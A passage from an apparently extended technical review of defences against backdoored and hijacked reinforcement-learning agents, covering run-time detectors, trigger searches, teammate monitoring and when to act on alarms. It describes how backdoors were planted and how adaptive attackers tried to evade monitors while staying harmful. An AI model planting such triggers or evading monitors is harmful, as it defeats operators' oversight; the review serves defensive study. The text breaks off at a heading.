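Here $s$ is the true observation and $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern. The mask $m$ is 1 where the attacker leaves the observation unchanged and 0 where the pattern goes. Guo and Huang used a 3 × 3 patch of random pixels in a corner of the screen, which changes 9 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 × 84 frame.

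The trigger can also be a sequence of actions by another agent, as in the attack by Wang and colleagues. The victim then observes only true joint positions, and no single observation has to look strange, so a detector that searches each frame for a suspicious patch would miss the trigger.

PolicyGuard covers both kinds by monitoring the observation together with the victim's action, because the attack succeeds only if the victim acts differently, whatever the trigger looks like.

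### Why the alarm has to come within a few steps

Guo and Huang found that a backdoored agent typically takes at least 7 consecutive harmful steps to fail in an Atari game, and 10 in the robot games. AD³ cannot raise an alarm in the first 400 steps of Pong, and the kicker's classifier takes around 90 steps. SHINE, the only earlier method that Guo and Huang consider effective against both kinds of trigger, can identify the harmful steps only after the whole episode, when the agent has already lost.

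They therefore tested PolicyGuard on only the first four steps after a backdoor takes over. An alarm during those steps leaves at least three steps to intervene in an Atari game and at least six in a robot game.

The defender in this scenario has bought or downloaded an agent and cannot inspect its weights or value function. The defender can only record what the agent observes and does, but can run it beforehand in a clean environment, free of triggers.

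### Scoring a step by how unfamiliar it is

PolicyGuard's score comes from a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over functions. For any set of inputs, it gives the function's values a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* determines how strongly the values at two inputs are related. PolicyGuard uses

$$k(h, h') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h - h' \rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length $\gamma$. Once fitted to data, a Gaussian process gives a prediction for any new input and a *posterior variance*, which measures how uncertain that prediction still is. The variance is low close to the data and high far away from it.

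The method has four steps:

1. The agent plays 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in the clean environment.
2. A recurrent network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, reads each observation and action and updates a summary $h_t$ of the episode so far. A small second network turns the last summary into a description of the whole episode.
3. The Gaussian process learns to predict the episode's final reward. Its kernel is a weighted sum of two parts, one comparing steps and the other comparing whole episodes.
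4. During deployment, PolicyGuard computes the posterior variance at every new step and uses it as the score.

The 20,000 episodes contain up to four million steps, far too many for an ordinary Gaussian process. PolicyGuard represents them with a few hundred learned reference points $Z$, called inducing points. The score of a step $x_t$ is

$$U(x_t) = K_{x_t x_t} - K_{x_t Z} K_{ZZ}^{-1} K_{Z x_t} + K_{x_t Z} K_{ZZ}^{-1} \Sigma K_{ZZ}^{-1} K_{Z x_t}$$

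where each $K$ contains kernel values between the inputs in its subscript. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data. The second is the reduction that the inducing points provide, and the third adds back the remaining uncertainty $\Sigma$ about the function's values at those points.

With one inducing point and $\Sigma = 0.1$ (an invented number), the formula becomes $U = 1 - 0.9k^2$. A step at the inducing point scores 0.10, one at distance $\gamma$ from it scores 0.67, and one at $2\gamma$ scores 0.98.

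The predicted reward matters only during fitting, when it influences which steps the recurrent network places close together. The monitor does not use it to decide when to raise an alarm.

### Borrowing the rest of the episode

The part of the kernel that compares episodes needs a summary of the complete episode, which isn't available while the agent is still playing. PolicyGuard fills the gap with *pseudo trajectories*. It takes a stored clean trajectory and replaces its first $t$ steps with what the agent has actually observed and done:

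$$\tilde{X}^{(i)} = \{x_1, \dots, x_t, \tilde{x}^{(i)}_{t+1}, \dots, \tilde{x}^{(i)}_T\}$$

At step 60 of a 200-step episode, for example, the pseudo trajectory consists of 60 real steps and 140 borrowed ones. The recurrent network reads them in order, so the borrowed steps cannot change its summary of step 60. They affect only the episode part of the score.

A single borrowed ending might fit badly, so PolicyGuard repeats the calculation with many stored trajectories. It discards the highest and lowest quarters of the resulting variances and averages the rest. Detection was noticeably worse with fewer than 64 pseudo trajectories.

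Guo and Huang support the method with two theoretical results. The first is that the variance of a normal step tends to zero as the number of clean trajectories grows. The second is that a triggered step has a higher expected score than a normal one. The proof of the second result assumes that triggered steps lie further from the inducing points, which is most of what needs proving. It also assumes that a step further from every inducing point must have a higher variance, which can be false when inducing points lie close together. The case for PolicyGuard therefore depends on its experiments.

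### Results in seven games

Guo and Huang tested pattern triggers in three Atari games and action triggers in four of the robot games by Bansal and colleagues. They planted each backdoor in two ways. A *learned* backdoor is part of the policy network, as in the original attacks. A *hard-coded* backdoor is an if-statement in the agent's program that switches to a separate losing policy when the exact trigger appears.

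| Game | Trigger | AUROC, learned backdoor | AUROC, hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Pattern | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| Breakout | Pattern | 0.869 | 0.878 |
| Space Invaders | Pattern | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | Actions | 0.766 | 0.827 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | Actions | 0.895 | 0.904 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Actions | 0.896 | 0.901 |
| Sumo Humans | Actions | 0.881 | 0.881 |

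For learned backdoors, the average is 0.856 with pattern triggers and 0.859 with action triggers. For hard-coded ones, it is 0.868 and 0.878.

The comparison includes three methods from image classification (STRIP, SCALE-UP and Neural Cleanse), SHINE, and the trigger search from *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022). Junfeng Guo is the first author of both *PolicyCleanse* and *PolicyGuard*.

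| Method | Triggers tested | Average AUROC, learned | Average AUROC, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Pattern | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| SCALE-UP | Pattern | 0.841 | 0.476 |
| Neural Cleanse | Pattern | 0.714 | 0.500 (black-box variant) |
| PolicyCleanse | Actions | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | Pattern / actions | 0.819 / 0.796 | 0.826 / 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | Pattern / actions | 0.856 / 0.859 | 0.868 / 0.878 |

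STRIP did better than PolicyGuard on learned pattern triggers, but it needs the probabilities that the policy assigns to each action. On hard-coded backdoors, four of the five earlier methods were no better than guessing. Guo and Huang explain that a hard-coded backdoor bypasses the policy's learned weights, so methods that search through the policy for a trigger have nothing to find. These searches probably also fail because a hard-coded backdoor is an if-statement that responds only to its exact trigger. A learned backdoor often reacts to inputs that only resemble its trigger, so a search can build on partial matches.

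SHINE also worked in the hard-coded test, and it slightly outperformed PolicyGuard on learned backdoors in the ant race, but it used the complete episode. PolicyGuard's main advantage over SHINE is therefore that it reaches similar or better accuracy early enough to be useful.

The hard-coded attack only makes sense against a user who cannot read the agent's program, because an if-statement like this would be fairly easy to spot.

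The normal examples seem to come from clean agents, not from the backdoored agents before their triggers appeared, so PolicyGuard could have scored well just by telling the two kinds of agent apart. The results for agents with hard-coded backdoors suggest otherwise, because those agents use the clean policy unchanged until the trigger appears, and PolicyGuard did at least as well on them.

### What an AUROC of 0.86 means for an alarm

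An operator cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.86 alone how many alarms would be false. That requires error rates at a particular threshold, which Guo and Huang report only for Q-Inception, a pattern-trigger attack from 2025.

| | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Harmful steps flagged | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Normal steps flagged | 10.1% | 9.7% |

PolicyGuard would raise about three false alarms every two seconds for an Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second, so it could not interrupt the game at every alarm.

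A stricter threshold would miss many more attacks. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. In Pong, the AUROC is 0.843, and the area under straight lines from the two ends of the curve to the reported point is 0.826, so the curve has little room to rise steeply at the start. If each further false alarm brings fewer extra detections, as is usual, PolicyGuard can flag at most about 40% of harmful steps at a 1% false alarm rate. The limit in Breakout is similar. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature detector caught more than two thirds of attacks at that rate, though it was detecting observation perturbations.

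Combining several steps could help, for example by raising an alarm only when at least three steps out of four are flagged. If errors were independent, this rule would catch about 74% of attacks in Pong within the four-step window and raise a false alarm in 0.4% of normal windows. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the recurrent network carries its summary from one step to the next, so the true figures would be worse. Guo and Huang did not test such a rule.

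They describe PolicyGuard only as a detector. They suggest that an operator could combine it with SHINE or replace flagged actions with safe default ones, but they tested neither response and give no win rates or game scores for an agent protected in this way.

Default actions would be hard to get right at the reported error rates. A Pong paddle can probably pause on one step in ten without losing many points, but a running humanoid robot needs nearly every action to keep its balance. The backdoors in these tests also stay active until the game ends, so the default policy would have to play the rest of the game.

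### Different triggers and an attacker who knows the method

PolicyGuard worked about equally well for patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels and for action triggers lasting from 5 to 20 steps. In the trigger-length test, its AUROC in the ant race stayed above 0.85, although the main results for that game are only 0.766 and 0.827. Guo and Huang don't explain the difference.

Random noise in the observations was more of a problem. Performance held up for magnitudes below 0.2 but dropped sharply beyond that. Real sensors are noisy, and all the tests took place in simulation. Guo and Huang acknowledge that the posterior variance may not be a reliable signal on a physical robot.

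PolicyGuard was also tested against two attacks designed to evade it. In the humanoid race and You Shall Not Pass, the attacker looked for harmful actions that would receive a normal score. It started from the victim's ordinary actions and added noise until the score matched the typical value for clean play, about 0.035. It then trained the victim to perform these actions after a trigger.

Poisoning the usual 20% of the training data did not teach the victim the backdoor at all, and 40% was still not enough. Above 40%, the backdoor began to work, but the victim won fewer games without the trigger, and its scores after the trigger rose well above normal. The attacker could not get an effective backdoor, good play without the trigger and low scores after it all at once.

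In the second attack, Guo and Huang searched for a pixel pattern that would minimise the posterior variance, trained a Breakout agent with that pattern as the trigger, and fitted a new Gaussian process. The AUROC was 0.837, slightly below the usual 0.869. They suggest that the drop was small because the pattern was too specific to the old model, and because the victim's harmful actions soon lead to unusual observations anyway.

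These results are encouraging but do not cover a determined attacker. In both tests, the defender refitted the Gaussian process after the attacker had finished, so the attacker could not respond. Adding noise to good actions is also a poor way to make an agent lose. In Pong, keeping the paddle still is ordinary behaviour, but at the right moment it loses a point. An attacker who searched for familiar actions with bad consequences might do much better.

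### Monitoring the policy's activations

A defender with access to the policy network can look for the backdoor in its activations, much as Caulfield Curley and colleagues did to classify a goalkeeper. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) developed this approach for triggers that blend into the environment.

Vyas and colleagues first showed that such triggers defeat an earlier defence by Bharti and colleagues, which removes from each observation whatever does not fit the patterns in clean play. That defence works against a white square in the corner of the Breakout screen, but Vyas and colleagues used a missing tile in the wall of bricks as the trigger. The game's rules make that particular gap practically impossible, but it looks natural enough that the defence left it in place. The defence also took several days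 to run, longer than training the agent.

For the detector, they used a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The lava's layout changes in every episode, and the trigger is two strips of lava that form a cross. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the work, explains how the backdoor was planted. Whenever the cross appeared during training, the agent earned a point for entering the lava and lost one for moving towards the goal. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent reached the goal in about 95% of episodes, as did a clean agent.

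The detector is very simple:

1. Record the activations of 64 units in the policy network over 10,000 clean episodes.
2. For each unit, set a lower and an upper bound, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its recorded values.
3. During deployment, count the activations that fall outside their bounds, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

With these percentiles, 4% of clean activations fall outside the bounds, an average of 2.6 of the 64 units at each step. The detector looks for counts well above this average.

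Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of percentiles with up to 80 alarm thresholds each. The best combination detected 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 for all nine pairs.

These figures look much better than PolicyGuard's, but they come from an easier test. The detector classifies whole episodes instead of single steps, and Vyas and colleagues tested it in one grid world, where the agent's network had 256 units. They also picked the combination that performed best on the test episodes. The thesis calls the 64 units "selected" and recommends using those that react most strongly to the trigger. If they chose the units that way, they used information about the trigger that a real defender would not have.

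The thesis describes its detector, Neural Watchdog, as a real-time system but does not report the detection delay. An alarm at the end of an episode would come after the agent had walked into the lava. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a post about the project on the blog Bentham's Gaze, suggests that a self-driving car could hand control to its human driver as soon as a trigger comes into view. The researchers did not test this or any other response, so this method has no recovery figure either.

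A hard-coded backdoor might also escape an activation monitor, because the original policy network would process the observation as usual while a separate program chose the action. If the trigger looked natural, the network's activations might well look normal too.

### Searching for the trigger before deployment

PolicyCleanse avoids the need for a fast alarm by testing the agent before anyone uses it. It trains an opponent to discover actions that make the agent fail, and then retrains the agent to ignore them. Guo and colleagues designed it for the competitive robot games, where the trigger is another agent's behaviour. For a fixed starting situation, the search repeats the following steps:

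1. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid, or 40 against an ant. At each step it receives the negative of the agent's reward.
2. It then stays inactive for 50 steps, while PolicyCleanse records how the agent does.
3. If the agent collapses, the opponent receives 1,000 points. Otherwise it loses 1,000.
4. The training algorithm (PPO) updates the opponent.

A humanoid collapses when it falls over. For an ant, PolicyCleanse first records the agent's losses $R$ (its negated rewards) in 500 runs against an inactive opponent. It then counts a loss as a collapse if it exceeds

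$$T = \operatorname{median}(R) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}\big|R - \operatorname{median}(R)\big|$$

The search closely resembles the way Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies, which can make even a runner without a backdoor fall over. The main difference is that PolicyCleanse's opponent stops acting after a short time. A clean agent can then recover, while an agent whose backdoor has been triggered keeps failing.

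Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of robot. Within 2,000 iterations, the search found a working trigger from at least 11.6% of starting situations for backdoored ants and 36.6% for backdoored humanoids. It found none for clean agents. Since one success is enough to identify a backdoor, PolicyCleanse classified every agent correctly once it had tried enough starting situations.

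The number of starting situations the search needs depends on the backdoor. In one test, three were enough to detect every backdoor. If each attempt had an 11.6% chance of success, however, it would take 38 independent attempts to have a 99% chance of finding the trigger. A full search of 2,500 iterations took about six hours on one graphics card, though searches from different starting situations can run in parallel.

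In several games, the triggers PolicyCleanse found resembled the attacker's but weren't identical, and they caused similar losses. This supports the idea that learned backdoors react to more than their exact trigger, and would help explain why PolicyCleanse scored 0.503 on hard-coded backdoors. Guo and Huang's comparison is somewhat unfair to PolicyCleanse on learned backdoors, because it scores detection step by step and PolicyCleanse was designed to classify whole agents.

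### Retraining as the response

Once PolicyCleanse has found triggers, it collects the trajectories in which the triggers made the agent fail. For each state in these trajectories, it searches for the action that would have earned the most reward from there on. The agent then learns to imitate the corrected trajectories, mixed with ordinary ones so that it keeps its normal skills. This takes about two more hours.

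The retrained agents won more often than the backdoored ones. In every game, their win rate was also at least 3% higher than that of agents repaired with Wang and colleagues' simpler fine-tuning method, using the same amount of data. Guo and colleagues show the win rates themselves only in charts. Humanoids performed best with about 1,500 discovered triggers, while using more than 1,000 made the ants worse.

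Retraining has a clear advantage over an alarm because it repairs the policy, so the agent can keep playing when the trigger appears. But it works only if the search finds the right triggers, and an attacker can prevent that. Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who made the losing behaviour less abrupt until PolicyCleanse could no longer find a trigger within 5,000 iterations. The attack succeeded in all four games after 10 to 13 rounds of adjustment.

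The evasion reduced the backdoor's effectiveness by more than 19.6%, and in three of the four games the trigger had little effect. The agent also took 14% to 59% more steps to fail. Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use this version, though they acknowledge that a better attack might avoid the trade-off. A slower failure would give a run-time monitor more steps to raise an alarm.

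A check before deployment also cannot find a backdoor inserted later. Vyas describes an attack that creates a backdoor in a cleanly trained agent while it is running, by flipping bits in the computer's memory to change the agent's weights. Against such an attack, the defender needs monitoring during operation.

Two recent methods are meant to combine monitoring or search with a response that does not require retraining. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) looks for trigger sequences by simulating many possible continuations of a game, then uses the same kind of planning during deployment to steer the agent away from their effects. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) measures how far an agent's behaviour drifts from normal while it operates, without needing rewards or examples of triggers. Its stated aim is to defend the agent as well as detect the backdoor, whereas the activation monitor can only detect it.

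## Team members that score one another's actions

If an attacker takes control of one agent in a team, its teammates may notice that it no longer acts as they expect. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) built a detector on this idea in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In four games it separated most attacks from normal play almost perfectly, though in one game an attacker that knew about the detector could usually avoid it. They did not test what the team should do after an alarm.

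The victim is the compromised team member. The attacker either chooses the victim's actions directly or perturbs its observations. Teammates don't need to know which, because both kinds of attack affect the victim's actions. A detector inside the victim would be less reliable, since an attacker with full control could ignore its alarms.

### Turning surprising actions into a score

The members first learn to play together for a shared reward, and their policies are then fixed. Each member has a separate recurrent network for each teammate. At each step, the network takes the member's own observations so far and outputs a probability for each action the teammate might take. It learns from 20,000 episodes of normal play, so the method is a form of anomaly detection.

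The member then scores the teammate's recent actions:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} \log \frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)}$$

Here $a_l$ is the action the teammate took at step $l$, $p_l$ is the predicted distribution and $w$ is the number of steps in the window. Until $w$ steps have passed, the score averages over all steps so far. An action contributes 0 if it was the most likely one and a negative number otherwise. The member raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

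Suppose that a teammate can attack, advance or retreat, and that the threshold is −1.5 (all the numbers are invented):

| Step | Attack | Advance | Retreat | Action taken | Contribution | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Attack | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Advance | −0.69 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Retreat | −2.77 | −1.16 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Retreat | −3.81 | −1.82 |

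The alarm comes at step 4. With a two-step window, it would come at step 3, when the last two contributions average −1.73.

Dividing by the highest probability takes the network's confidence into account. If the network gives all three actions about the same probability, any choice adds almost nothing to the score. This is sensible, but it means a member cannot detect an attack while its teammate's normal behaviour is unpredictable.

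### Four cooperative games

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two StarCraft II battles, a game of tag in which three agents hunt a prey, and Level-Based Foraging, in which five agents collect food on an 8 × 8 grid. One attack used a policy trained to minimise the team's reward through the victim's actions. The other perturbed the victim's observations to steer it towards harmful actions. The researchers ran 400 episodes per attack and counted an attack as detected if any teammate raised an alarm.

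| Game | Team size | AUROC, attack on actions | AUROC, attack on observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, "2s3z" | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, "MMM" | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

These scores use an average over the episode so far. In the MMM battle, which can last 150 steps, both attacks took fewer than 10 steps to detect on average, with a false alarm rate close to zero. When the attack started at a random point in the first half of the episode, the delay rose to at most about 20 steps. Detection in tag took a larger share of the episode, which lasts 25 steps. Agents in tag have only five actions, and at the start all five look about equally likely to a teammate. StarCraft units have more than ten actions, including some that a normal unit would almost never choose.

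A shorter window can catch an attack sooner, as in the example, but its average fluctuates more, so the threshold has to be lower to avoid false alarms. Kazari and colleagues found that short windows slowed detection in the MMM battle at a false alarm rate of 1%.

The false alarm rates are per episode and seem to count only alarms about the member chosen as the victim. In a real team, members would all monitor one another. If each of ten members had an independent 1% chance of being falsely accused in a normal episode, at least one would be falsely accused in almost 10% of such episodes.

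### An attacker that keeps its score normal

The researchers also trained attackers that had access to the teammates' predictions and tried to lower the team's reward while keeping the victim's score normal. In both StarCraft battles and tag, the attackers that were harder to detect did less damage. To keep its score normal, the victim had to act more like a normal teammate, which helped the team.

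Level-Based Foraging was an exception. One attacker there did as much damage as the unrestricted attack, but the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a member's observations may reveal too little about what its teammates should do, or that the task may need such precise cooperation that a small change in one member's behaviour ruins it. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely in this game, because the teammates' predictions were good enough for the same detector to reach an AUROC of 0.979 against the unrestricted attack.

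### Actions that are numbers

A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as the force on each joint, and not a choice from a menu. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the detector to this case. The network now predicts a bell-shaped distribution over the teammate's next action, with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$, and the score for one step becomes

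$$z_t = \log \frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_t - \mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (a_t - \mu_t)$$

The score is minus half the squared distance between the actual and the predicted action, measured in units of the predicted spread. If the prediction is right, each of the action's $d$ dimensions adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so the mean score is always $-d/2$. For walking robots with four-dimensional actions, the mean should be −2, and the measured average was −2.010.

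The earlier score has no such fixed mean. With predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a normal teammate scores −0.45 on average, but it scores close to 0 when its next action is nearly certain or completely unpredictable. The same threshold is therefore stricter at some moments than at others. Because the newer score has a fixed mean, the researchers could replace the average with a running sum of deviations, a standard sequential test. This raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.995 for a victim acting at random in the walking game, but the average did better against one of the stealthy attacks.

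The table shows the team's reward under each attack, followed by the detector's AUROC. In the game Multiwalker, five robots carry a package. Tag and World Comm are pursuit games, and in Pistonball ten pistons move a ball.

| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| Trained to minimise reward | −107.6 / 0.996 | 64.9 / 0.993 | 26.7 / 0.995 | 83.1 / 0.999 |
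| Random actions | −75.6 / 0.995 | 68.1 / 0.843 | 30.4 / 0.677 | 202.1 / 0.997 |
| Small changes along a gradient | −42.7 / 0.674 | 90.4 / 0.653 | 34.7 / 0.884 | 215.1 / 0.581 |
| Avoids detection, less cautious | −96.9 / 0.929 | 65.1 / 0.988 | 27.8 / 0.992 | 95.5 / 0.907 |
| Avoids detection, more cautious | −89.6 / 0.954 | 69.2 / 0.968 | 30.1 / 0.912 | 139.3 / 0.876 |

The detector was excellent against the most harmful attack in every game. However, the results don't fully support Kazari and colleagues' claim that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape it. In Tag, random actions did 91% as much damage as the worst attack, but the detector's AUROC against them was only 0.843. In World Comm, they did about two thirds as much damage as the worst attack, with an AUROC of 0.677, although the researchers call that loss negligible. In Pistonball, the less cautious of the attackers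 that try to avoid detection did 91% as much damage as the worst attack while lowering the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.907.

The most harmful attacks took fewer than five steps on average to detect, at a very low false alarm rate. This average excludes missed attacks, whereas the 2023 study counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the episode, so the two delays are not directly comparable.

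When each member looked for anomalies in its own observations instead of its teammates' actions, the AUROC was between 0.5 and 0.61, so members have to know or infer one another's actions. The original method needs a separate network for each member to monitor each teammate, or 90 for a team of ten. Sharing one network among all the members that monitor the same teammate cuts this to ten, and detection was about as good.

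### Robots that spread out over an area

Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025), in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, applied a similar method to robots that divide up an area for surveillance. These are not reinforcement learning agents. They follow Lloyd's algorithm, a fixed rule in which each robot repeatedly moves towards the centre of its own region $W$, the set of points closer to it than to any other robot:

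$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \int_W \lVert q - x \rVert^2 \, dq$$

The robots keep out of one another's regions, so a hijacked robot can take over a place by moving there. The others then stay away, so none of them observes what happens there.

The detector estimates how likely each robot's latest movement $a$ would be under normal behaviour, given the context $s$, which consists of the positions of the other robots and the borders of the area. It uses a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that learns an invertible transformation $T$ from a simple distribution $p_u$ to the distribution of normal movements. The likelihood is then

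$$p(a \mid s) = p_u\big(T^{-1}(a \mid s)\big)\,\big|\det J_{T^{-1}}(a)\big|$$

where the determinant corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around $a$. The network trained on 350 simulated deployments without any attacks. The detector then averages the log-likelihoods of all of a robot's movements so far and flags the robot if the average is too low.

Wenger and colleagues tested five kinds of hijacked robot, or antagonist, in 1,000 simulated runs each. The detector caught at least 80% of every kind while flagging fewer than 5% of normal robots. Most of the exact rates appear only in a chart, but the differences are clear:

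| Antagonist | How it reaches its target | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Drives straight there | Easier than the subtler strategies |
| Sneaky | Behaves normally at first, then approaches in small steps | Slowest, because the misbehaviour starts late |
| Aggressive Weibull | Follows the normal rule but strongly favours points near the target | 88.3%, or 96.1% without antagonists that failed to hold their target |
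| Weibull | Does the same with a weaker preference | Harder, especially if it starts in a good position |
| Spoofing | Drives straight there while reporting false, normal-looking positions | Depends on one sudden jump, when it starts reporting its true position |

They also ran 206 deployments with three to five real robots. Detection was slightly worse than in simulation. Spoofing was a notable problem because the test area was small, so the jump in the reported position was sometimes too short to lower the average enough. Their later paper, *Data-Based Detection of Antagonistic Agents in a Robot Swarm* (2026), considers patrolling robots that poachers might hijack.

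### How an average can hide a brief attack

An average over the whole run gives old behaviour as much weight as new behaviour. Suppose that normal movements have a log-likelihood of 6, an antagonist's movements −2, and the threshold for the average is 3 (again, invented numbers). A robot that misbehaves from the start sets off an alarm immediately. If it makes four bad movements and then behaves normally, its average is back above 3 after seven normal ones:

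$$\frac{4 \times (-2) + 7 \times 6}{11} \approx 3.1$$

The detector updates its output at every step, so it would then classify the robot as normal again. Wenger and colleagues observed this with an aggressive Weibull antagonist, which the detector flagged early and later cleared. Keeping the first alarm active would prevent this, but every false alarm would also last until the end of the run.

A robot with a good record is even harder to catch. After 30 normal movements, it would take 19 bad ones to bring the average below the threshold. This is probably also why some attacks in the MMM battle took longer to detect when they started partway through an episode.

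A single movement can set off an alarm if it is unlikely enough. After the same 30 movements, one jump with a log-likelihood of −200 would lower the average to −0.6. In simulation, the average therefore caught most spoofing robots, while a rule that counted unusual movements was unsuitable for detecting them. Flagging a robot after any unusual movement would also catch short attacks, but it produced too many false alarms in long runs.

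### Ignoring, excluding or replacing a member

Kazari and colleagues suggest removing or replacing a compromised member, or changing how the others behave, but tested none of these responses. They also treat an alarm from a single teammate as enough, so an attacker who could send false alarms through the compromised member could get healthy teammates removed. Requiring several members to agree would make this harder. The 2025 study mentions this option but did not test it either.

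Wenger and colleagues tried exclusion in an example run. Once the detector flagged the antagonist, the other robots ignored its position and divided the whole area among themselves. One of them moved to the antagonist's target, so the antagonist no longer had it to itself. Exclusion is promising because it needs no physical control over the hijacked robot, but one run can't show how often it works. At a 5% false alarm rate, a swarm of 20 would also exclude about one healthy robot per run. That may do little harm here, since the excluded robot would keep monitoring its region.

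Cutting off a teammate is riskier when the members rely on each other's information. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tested a detector on such a team, a network of traffic lights trained with reinforcement learning to exchange messages with their neighbours. The detector combined each light's behaviour with its use of the communication network. When 10 of the 100 lights were compromised and always showed the same phase, its AUROC was 0.982. It flagged exactly as many lights as the attacker controlled, a number that a real operator would not know. Even with this advantage, its F1 score was 0.76, which means that about a quarter of the flagged lights were healthy.

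The response was to cut communication with the flagged lights. It helped in some conditions but failed to meet the success criteria in all of them, and it did statistically significant harm in one test where the attacker added random noise to the sensors. The detectors performed close to chance against random noise, so the response probably cut off many healthy lights. It also leaves a compromised light in charge of its own intersection, so if the attacker controls the light's actions, ignoring its messages does not stop the damage.

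Teams of language-model agents differ because their operator may be able to repair a compromised member. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare each agent's activations with the average from normal runs and flag any agent whose activations point in a different direction. They then push that agent's activations back towards the average instead of isolating it. Teams protected this way completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% under methods that isolate the agent.

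A team could also learn to cope with compromised members without identifying them. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), a central policy learns to choose actions for the whole team that work well even if some unknown members replace theirs. This avoids the harm from false accusations, but the operator does not find out which member needs repair.

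## What false alarms and misses cost and where to set the threshold

Whether an agent should act on an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct, and on what the response gains or loses if the alarm is correct or false. The runner in You Shall Not Pass is a good worked example because Gleave and colleagues measured its win rate with and without masking, against both an adversary and an ordinary opponent.

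### When masking pays

Suppose that the opponent is an adversary with probability $p$. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the victim's expected performance under attack without and with the mitigation, and let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the same quantities in normal play. The mitigation is worth using when

$$pA_1 + (1-p)N_1 > pA_0 + (1-p)N_0$$

Write $G = A_1 - A_0$ for the gain under attack and $L = N_0 - N_1$ for the loss in normal play. If both are positive, the condition becomes

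$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Masking raises the runner's win rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%, so $G$ is 85 points. It lowers the win rate against the ordinary opponent from 53% to 22%, so $L$ is 31 points. The break-even probability is $31/(31+85)$, or about 27%. If the probability that the runner faces an adversary is 40%, its expected win rate is 52.8% with masking and 37.4% without. At 10%, the expected win rates are 29.7% with masking and 49.1% without.

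The calculation assumes there are no draws, so every episode the opponent doesn't win counts as a win for the runner. This holds in You Shall Not Pass, where the blocker wins whenever the runner fails to reach the line. In a game with draws, the designer would have to decide what a draw is worth.

The break-even probability also assumes that masking starts at the first step, as it did in the experiment. A detector takes time to raise an alarm, and masking doesn't help a runner that has already fallen. If late masking kept only half of the gain from a correct alarm but all of the loss from a false one, the break-even probability would rise to 42%. But a late false alarm also does less damage, so the true figure depends on whether the gain or the loss shrinks faster with delay, which nobody has measured for the runner.

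In Kick and Defend, the same rule produces very different results for different kickers. The table shows these results, calculated from the win rates that Safe RL Team published for its re-implementation. Each kicker's win rates are averaged over three adversaries and three ordinary goalkeepers.

| Victim | Wins against adversaries, normal → masked | Wins against ordinary opponents, normal → masked | Mask when $p$ exceeds |
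|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 30.1% → 99.4% | 48.9% → 25.1% | 26% |
| Kicker 1 | 37.5% → 14.2% | 57.8% → 2.2% | Never |
| Kicker 2 | 32.3% → 7.4% | 34.0% → 10.0% | Never |
| Kicker 3 | 17.5% → 34.2% | 38.5% → 31.1% | 31% |

The runner's break-even point is almost the same as in the original study, although its win rates differ. Masking makes the first two kickers worse against both kinds of goalkeeper, so they should never mask, however good the detector is. The third kicker's average combines very different results against different adversaries. Masking raised its win rate against one of them from 16.8% to 58.8% and lowered it against another from 17.8% to 0.4%.

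The team's handling of relative positions probably explains much of this. Caulfield Curley and colleagues got better results from masking after an alarm, with their kickers gaining about 17 points on average. If the whole gain came from the episodes with an alarm, each correct alarm added about 18.6 points, with either kind of classifier input. They did not measure the loss from a false alarm. If that loss were 5 points, masking would break even when an alarm had a 21% chance of being correct. If it were 20 points, the chance would need to be 52%.

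### Which error does more harm

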